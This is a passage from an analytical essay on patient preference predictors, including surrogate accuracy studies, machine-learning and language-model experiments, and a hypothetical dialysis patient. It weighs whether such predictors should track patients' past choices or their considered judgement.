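The question has two readings, because someone can have the capacity to decide and still decide in a panic. It could mean what the patient would in fact have chosen, fear included, or it could mean their considered judgement. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, describe the surrogate's goal both ways, as doing what the patient "would choose" and as doing what the patient "would endorse". The two differ when a patient's choices include lapses.

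### How accurate surrogates are

The debate about software usually starts from the finding that surrogates predict patients' preferences correctly about 68% of the time. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler obtained this figure in a 2006 review, which they describe in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). They pooled 16 studies in which patients imagined being unable to decide and said which treatments they would want, while their surrogates separately guessed the answers. In one scenario, the patient had been in a coma for months after a stroke and needed a machine to breathe, and the question was whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped. The studies collected 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. They covered 151 scenarios, more than 90% of which involved treatment needed to keep the patient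 alive.

The 68% therefore measures how well surrogates predict answers to hypothetical questions. The researchers had little alternative, because nobody can find out what incapacitated patients want. They suspect that surrogates predict less accurately in real cases, when they are grieving and under stress.

In the studies they reviewed, surrogates were no more accurate if the patient had picked them or had discussed treatment with them. The evidence on discussion is mixed, though. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, includes a 1994 study that linked earlier discussion to considerably better predictions. The median accuracy in that review was 71%.

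As with digital twins, the percentage of correct predictions means little without a baseline. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their surrogates considered treatments for a stroke. Surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so someone who had never met them could have scored 97.5% by always answering yes. Agreement between surrogates and patients, measured by kappa, was only 0.18. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree.

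Shalowitz and colleagues found something similar with a crude rule. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. On the scenarios where the researchers could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than the rest. The surrogates may also have been right about unusual patients whom the rule got wrong, so their personal knowledge could still be useful despite the similar scores.

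Earp and colleagues go further and write that surrogates are barely better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the 68% figure if chance means a coin toss, although it fits some of the kappa figures. At one point they limit the claim to cases where it is medically unclear which treatment is best.

People can also know what a patient wants and still not recommend it. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) reports a study in which 5,965 people read about seriously ill older adults and recommended what a surrogate should do. When the patient had left a directive asking for life-sustaining treatment, participants recommended it for 66.3% of patients without dementia and 41.0% of patients with dementia. A better prediction of the patient's wishes would not have closed that gap, because the participants already knew what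 the patient had asked for.

### Predictions from other people and from the patient's own records

Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed a patient preference predictor in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*. A large survey would collect people's background, health, values and experiences, along with the treatment they would want in various scenarios. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a patient would want. Shalowitz and colleagues had earlier given the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If 90% of similar people would refuse antibiotics in his position, that is strong evidence that he would refuse them too.

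Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a demographic group. In response, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version called the P4. They would further train a language model on the patient's emails, blog posts, medical records and past treatment decisions, or on answers the patient gave to questions about treatment while still well. The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want, how sure they would be, and how they would want others to make the decision. It could also cite its evidence. In an example from their later work, it finds a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father was after a stroke.

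*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a P4 is unnecessary if there is already evidence of the patient's wishes, and can't help if there isn't. John's email is an example of the first case, but only if somebody finds it among thirty years of correspondence. The P4 would be most useful between these two cases, when many weak hints point the same way, but its answer would also be hardest to check then.

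### What researchers have built so far

Nobody has yet completed and formally tested the full P4. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they are working on a prototype. The nearest thing to the full P4 came from a team that included two of their critics, Starke and Jox.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The team trained one model on demographic facts, another on the kind of data found in medical records, and a third on richer information about personal preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted more accurately than the participants' partners. How good 70.6% is depends on how accurate it would have been to predict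 the most common answer for everyone.

Two other experiments used language models. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues ran a strict held-out test. They gave GPT-4 28 of a patient's choices between two cancer treatments, which differed in expected survival, cost and side effects on daily life, and had it predict 20 more by the same patient. It got 70.5% right. But the 50 patients were synthetic, generated from the survey answers of real people with a history of cancer. Because synthetic patients have no considered judgement, the test could only show how well GPT-4 predicted their pattern of choices.

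In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), fifteen participants aged 40 or over trained an agent running on GPT-4o to speak for them and considered five scenarios about resuscitation, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. They agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time. The study was meant to explore how people would want to use such an agent, and it is too small to show how accurate one would be.

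Earp and colleagues also find the original 85% figure in the interview study of digital twins encouraging, although a model could reach most of that without knowing anything about the individual.

### What held-out treatment choices would validate

All of these tests used answers to hypothetical questions. Real treatment decisions have higher stakes and might be a better test, but it can be unclear what a model should predict. Biller-Andorno (2021), in *Up close and personal*, describes how her team faced this problem when it planned a tool to predict code status, the instruction in a patient's record about whether staff should attempt resuscitation. The team could train the tool to predict the code status a patient had, the one the patient would have wanted, or the one that patient and doctor would have agreed on after talking it through.

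*End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in patients' records agreed with the preferences they had expressed in only 30.2% of cases. A model that predicted all of those orders would have matched the patients' preferences only 30.2% of the time. Many of the mismatches may not be lapses by the patients, since a doctor can write an order without asking them.

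A tester could avoid that problem by using only decisions the patient made personally, such as agreeing to an operation or refusing a drug. Success would show that the model can predict what the patient chooses while awake and able to choose, in the kinds of situation they have already faced. It might show that the model has learned how much discomfort they accept for a better chance of recovery. It would be weaker evidence about whether they would want to stay on a ventilator, a decision most people have never faced. It also would not show whether the model had learned the patient's considered judgement or the lapses in judgement behind some of their past decisions.

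In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can fully validate a prediction about an incapacitated patient. The patient can't answer now, may have left no record of their views, and may die. If they recover, the experience may have changed their views. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on hypothetical scenarios and, where possible, on people close to losing capacity. Researchers could record these people's views shortly before they lose capacity and again after they recover.

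This second group would be much more informative, because their situation is real. But only survivors can answer afterwards, and a larger share of them will have received treatment than of those who died. So a predictor that leans towards treatment could look better in this group than it would among all patients.

### A patient who skipped treatment out of fear

Suppose a man with kidney failure has had 100 appointments for dialysis, in which a machine cleans his blood. He is terrified of the needles. His sister went with him to 80 appointments, and he had the treatment every time. He was supposed to go to the other 20 alone, and he skipped 18. Whenever a nurse asked him about it on a calm day, he said he wanted the dialysis and wished he had gone. He now has a severe infection and is unconscious. His doctors think he could recover if they continue dialysis, and he will die if they stop.

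Suppose that what the patient told the nurse was his considered judgement, and that it applied to all 100 appointments. One model has learned to match his behaviour, so it predicts that he accepts dialysis when his sister is there and refuses it when he is alone. The other has learned to match his judgement, so it predicts that he always accepts.

| | Choice accuracy | Judgement accuracy | Advice now |
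|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-matching model | 98% | 80% | Continue if his sister is there, stop if she isn't |
| Judgement-matching model | 82% | 100% | Continue |

The behaviour-matching model is easily the best at predicting his past choices. But if doctors followed it, his life would depend on whether his sister had reached the hospital.

The model could even be right about what he would choose if he woke up alone and saw the needle. But he stayed away from appointments to avoid being frightened, and he isn't frightened while he is unconscious. To use his refusals as a guide, the doctors would have to imagine him afraid and then let him die because of that fear.

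When the patient talked to the nurse, he was thinking about going home after each session. If his doctors come to believe that he will never regain consciousness, those conversations no longer show what he would want. Shalowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Without better evidence about him, the judgement-matching model should be much less confident and might reasonably advise stopping treatment.

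He may also have told the nurse what she wanted to hear. It would support what he said if he had asked his sister to come because he knew he would otherwise stay at home. If he had told his sister privately that he was tired of dialysis, and had skipped sessions on days when he wasn't afraid, the missed appointments would deserve more weight. He could have settled much of this by reviewing the missed appointments with his doctor while he was well.

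Somebody therefore has to decide whether the attendance record should go into the model and how much it should count. Sharadin, in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, calls these the problems of scope and weight, and adds that several reasonable models may solve them differently. Earp and colleagues mention that a simple way to adjust the weight is to train the model on some documents more times than on others. A developer could do this to make the calm conversations count for more than the missed appointments. If this worked, the model's score on past choices would fall, so tuning the weights to raise that score would move them the wrong way.

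### Is a prediction an exercise of autonomy?

Many critics say that a correct prediction is not enough to respect a patient's autonomy. Some hold that a decision made for a patient should be based only on reasons the patient would have considered. Others argue that a machine can't appreciate those reasons, or that people may object to having their wishes inferred from sources such as their social media posts.

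Earp and colleagues reply that the P4 would use the patient's own words and choices instead of demographic averages. They also think the critics hold a machine to a stricter standard than a relative. If a grandfather has told his family that he wouldn't want treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, they can respect his wish without understanding his reasons. But the grandfather made that decision himself and his family only passed it on, whereas a model, or a relative who guesses, would be inferring a wish he never expressed.

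Their better reply is that people could agree to a P4 in advance and choose what it may read. They also welcome a suggestion from the commentators Ballantyne and Style that the P4 could draft an advance directive for the person to correct while they still can. The corrected directive would be the person's own decision, and the corrections would reveal some of the model's mistakes. Neither reply helps a patient who never heard of the P4.

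Relatives may not see their role as the designers of predictors do. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor. The other five would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that a very accurate P4 might leave families and doctors morally or legally obliged to follow it, even when they believed another choice would be better for the patient. That obligation would be dangerous for the man on dialysis if the P4 were judged accurate because it predicted his attendance well.

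### Choices made in health

Healthy people may be poor judges of life with a serious illness or disability. One example in a Harvard Gazette interview (2025) is a young person who says they wouldn't want to live without their legs. According to the interview, people report a better quality of life a year after some devastating injuries, including severe spinal cord injuries, than they did before. A model could correctly predict the young person's statement and still be wrong about what they would want after a year in a wheelchair.

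*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stay stable, but about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably. The paper argues that surrogates face the same difficulty. Earp and colleagues agree, and add that a P4 could use data from the last few weeks, when a relative may not have seen the patient. Recent data would help with a slow illness, but not when a healthy person has a sudden accident.

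Comparing a model with a surrogate is fair if the choice is between the two, but it doesn't make an outdated preference a good guide for either. An incapacitated patient may still show distress or pleasure. Earp and colleagues agree that doctors should look for such signs, as clues to earlier wishes and because they may matter in their own right.

### Errors that nobody can correct

A shopping assistant that orders the wrong coffee can learn from its owner's complaint, but if doctors stop treatment because of a wrong prediction, the patient dies and nobody finds out that the prediction was wrong. A hospital could therefore use a predictor for years without learning how often this happened.

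For this reason, critics such as Biller-Andorno and colleagues argue that a P4 should clearly outperform surrogates before anyone uses it to question their judgement or settle their disputes. Earp and colleagues concede that the case for a P4 is strongest if it is substantially more accurate than surrogates, but argue that an equally accurate one could still help patients without relatives and relieve families of some of the burden. They would normally use it alongside relatives and doctors. In their 2024 paper, they suggest that it should report how uncertain it is, since language models can sound confident when they have little evidence.

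A stated probability is useful only if people also decide how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a patient thinks that wrongly stopping treatment is four times as bad as wrongly continuing it. If *q* is the probability that they would refuse treatment, stopping is the better choice only when

4 × (1 − q) < q

which means that *q* must be above 80%. A model that is 70% sure the patient would refuse would be a reason to continue. Someone who most fears a long decline on machines might reverse the ratio, and stopping would then be better whenever *q* is above 20%. People could state this ratio in advance, along with their treatment preferences. But the formula gives sensible advice only if *q* is the probability that they would refuse on reflection. For the man on dialysis, a model that estimated *q* from the appointments he was meant to attend alone would put it at 90%, and the doctors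 would stop.
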